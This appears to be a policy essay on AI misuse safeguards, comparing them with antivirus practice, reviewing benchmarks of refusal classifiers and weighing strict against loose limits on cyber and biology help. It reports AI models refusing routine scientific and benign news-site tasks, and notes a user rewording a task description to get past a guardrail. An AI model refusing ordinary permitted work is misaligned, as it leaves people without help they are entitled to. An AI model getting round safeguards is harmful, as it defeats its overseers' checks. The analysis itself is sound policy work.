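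Publishing criteria is riskier for AI developers than for antivirus vendors, because a request can often follow the rules and still be just as harmful. If a developer announces that it allows security testing on the user's own systems, attackers will say that they own the systems. Anthropic's four categories are a sensible compromise, since professionals can learn from them what to expect, but they don't reveal the classifier's confidence threshold. Wybitul wants developers to publish the credentials required for each kind of help so that people can get them in advance. These rules are safer to publish, because an attacker who reads them still has to obtain the credentials.

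Appeals need more redesign to work for AI refusals. When NirSoft's developer persuades a vendor that a tool is harmless, the vendor can clear that file for everyone. A successful appeal over one AI request doesn't help the next person who words it differently, and it comes too late for a defender who needed the answer during an attack. To be useful, the appeal should lead to a new training example for the classifier, a clearer rule or a change in the user's access. In July 2026, Anthropic invited comments on its cybersecurity safeguards by email and opened a program on HackerOne, a site for reporting security flaws, where outsiders could submit jailbreaks, which are requests the safeguards should have blocked but didn't. Giving equal attention to false alarms would correct some of the imbalance that small software developers complained about.

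Independent testing of AI safeguards has begun. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* describes BELLS, a benchmark that compares products for monitoring chatbots and, like AV-Comparatives' tests, counts false positives as well as misses. The specialized products it tested did poorly. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports on another benchmark, in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI tended to refuse routine scientific questions more often than questions with a hidden biosecurity risk.

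If the second result holds up, these developers could not fix the problem by making their safeguards stricter or looser, because the safeguards ranked the requests in the wrong order. But the risky questions came from people trying to disguise them, so the test may have been unusually hard. LatchBio also could not separate the effects of the classifiers from those of the companies' other safeguards.

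The classifiers keep changing, so AI tests also go out of date faster. Testing a model without the classifiers doesn't help, because the public can't use that version, as The Batch noted in *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. On the Agents' Last Exam test, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so a tester would have to give both models the same tasks to measure the safeguards' effect.

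Judging context rather than keywords looks like the easiest practice to copy. Mike Loukides, a technology writer, found that Claude Sonnet's guardrails stopped a task involving news sites. According to another Claude session, the cause was the phrase "vulnerabilities, exploits, threat reporting" in the description of one site. Loukides changed the description, but the original session still didn't work, so the explanation may have been incomplete. Even so, those words are harmless in a list of news sites, and a safeguard based on the whole task should have treated them that way.

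Kaspersky's scanner can detect that a copy of mIRC is in the Windows folder, but an AI model often has only the user's word for the context of a request. Developers should therefore give more weight to what their systems can observe, such as the account's history and the computers an agent is working on. This matters most for agents, which, as Campbell and colleagues point out, can't stop in the middle of a task to ask what the user meant.

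### The case for strict limits

The best argument for strict limits on what a model will do is that a developer can loosen a limit later but can't recall a dangerous answer. Users who run into the limit still get help from a weaker model, so each false alarm does limited harm, while a single miss could kill people. And if the model offers help that nothing else does, refusing keeps that help from an attacker.

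Judging users more carefully doesn't fully solve the problem, because the most dangerous ones may be the best at appearing legitimate. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors disguise harmful work as ordinary research, and cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programs. Legitimate work can also look alarming. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating toxic parts of snake venom, and makers of live vaccines have to grow the germ the vaccine protects against. If neither the request nor the user's apparent identity distinguishes harmful work from legitimate work, the remaining option is to limit the ability itself.

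This argument depends on the ability being rare and the possible harm being extreme. It is much weaker once a rival model can do the same work. It also leaves out some of the harm caused by a refusal when a defender needs help within an hour, or when thousands of companies leave flaws in place because the model wouldn't look for them.

### The case for looser limits

In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe draws on long experience in the industry to argue that extra help is worth more to defenders than to attackers. Testers whom companies hire to break in succeed alarmingly often, so attackers already have enough ways into most networks, while defenders lack the labor to find and fix all their security flaws. Saxe also thinks the useful defensive tools will come from a wide range of people, including students and hobbyists, whom a locked-down model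 would exclude.

Saxe supports this with history. People raised similar fears about Metasploit, fuzzing (feeding a program random input to find flaws) and Kali Linux, a free operating system full of hacking tools. Saxe thinks those who said these tools would help defenders more than attackers were right each time.

Determined attackers also have alternatives. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* reports that state-sponsored groups switched to running models on their own machines after AI companies banned them. Rescorla thinks guardrails are only modestly effective and recommends focusing on the damage that misuse causes.

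AI had not produced a surge in successful attacks by mid-2026, which Saxe takes as a sign that attackers were not short of new flaws. But the limits Saxe wants to remove may have helped prevent a surge, because Anthropic had restricted its strongest hacking model since April. Metasploit's history is also less reassuring than it looks, because the tool mostly packages exploits for known flaws, whereas Mythos finds new ones. Rescorla, who shares Saxe's doubts about guardrails, thinks AI currently favors attackers and may do so for some time.

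The two cases partly concern different subjects. A company that learns of a flaw in its software can repair it, sometimes within days, using the same information that would help a thief exploit it. Knowing how to make a virus more dangerous does not provide a cure. Anthropic could therefore reasonably let people search source code for flaws, starting in September 2026, while still sending virology questions to a weaker model.
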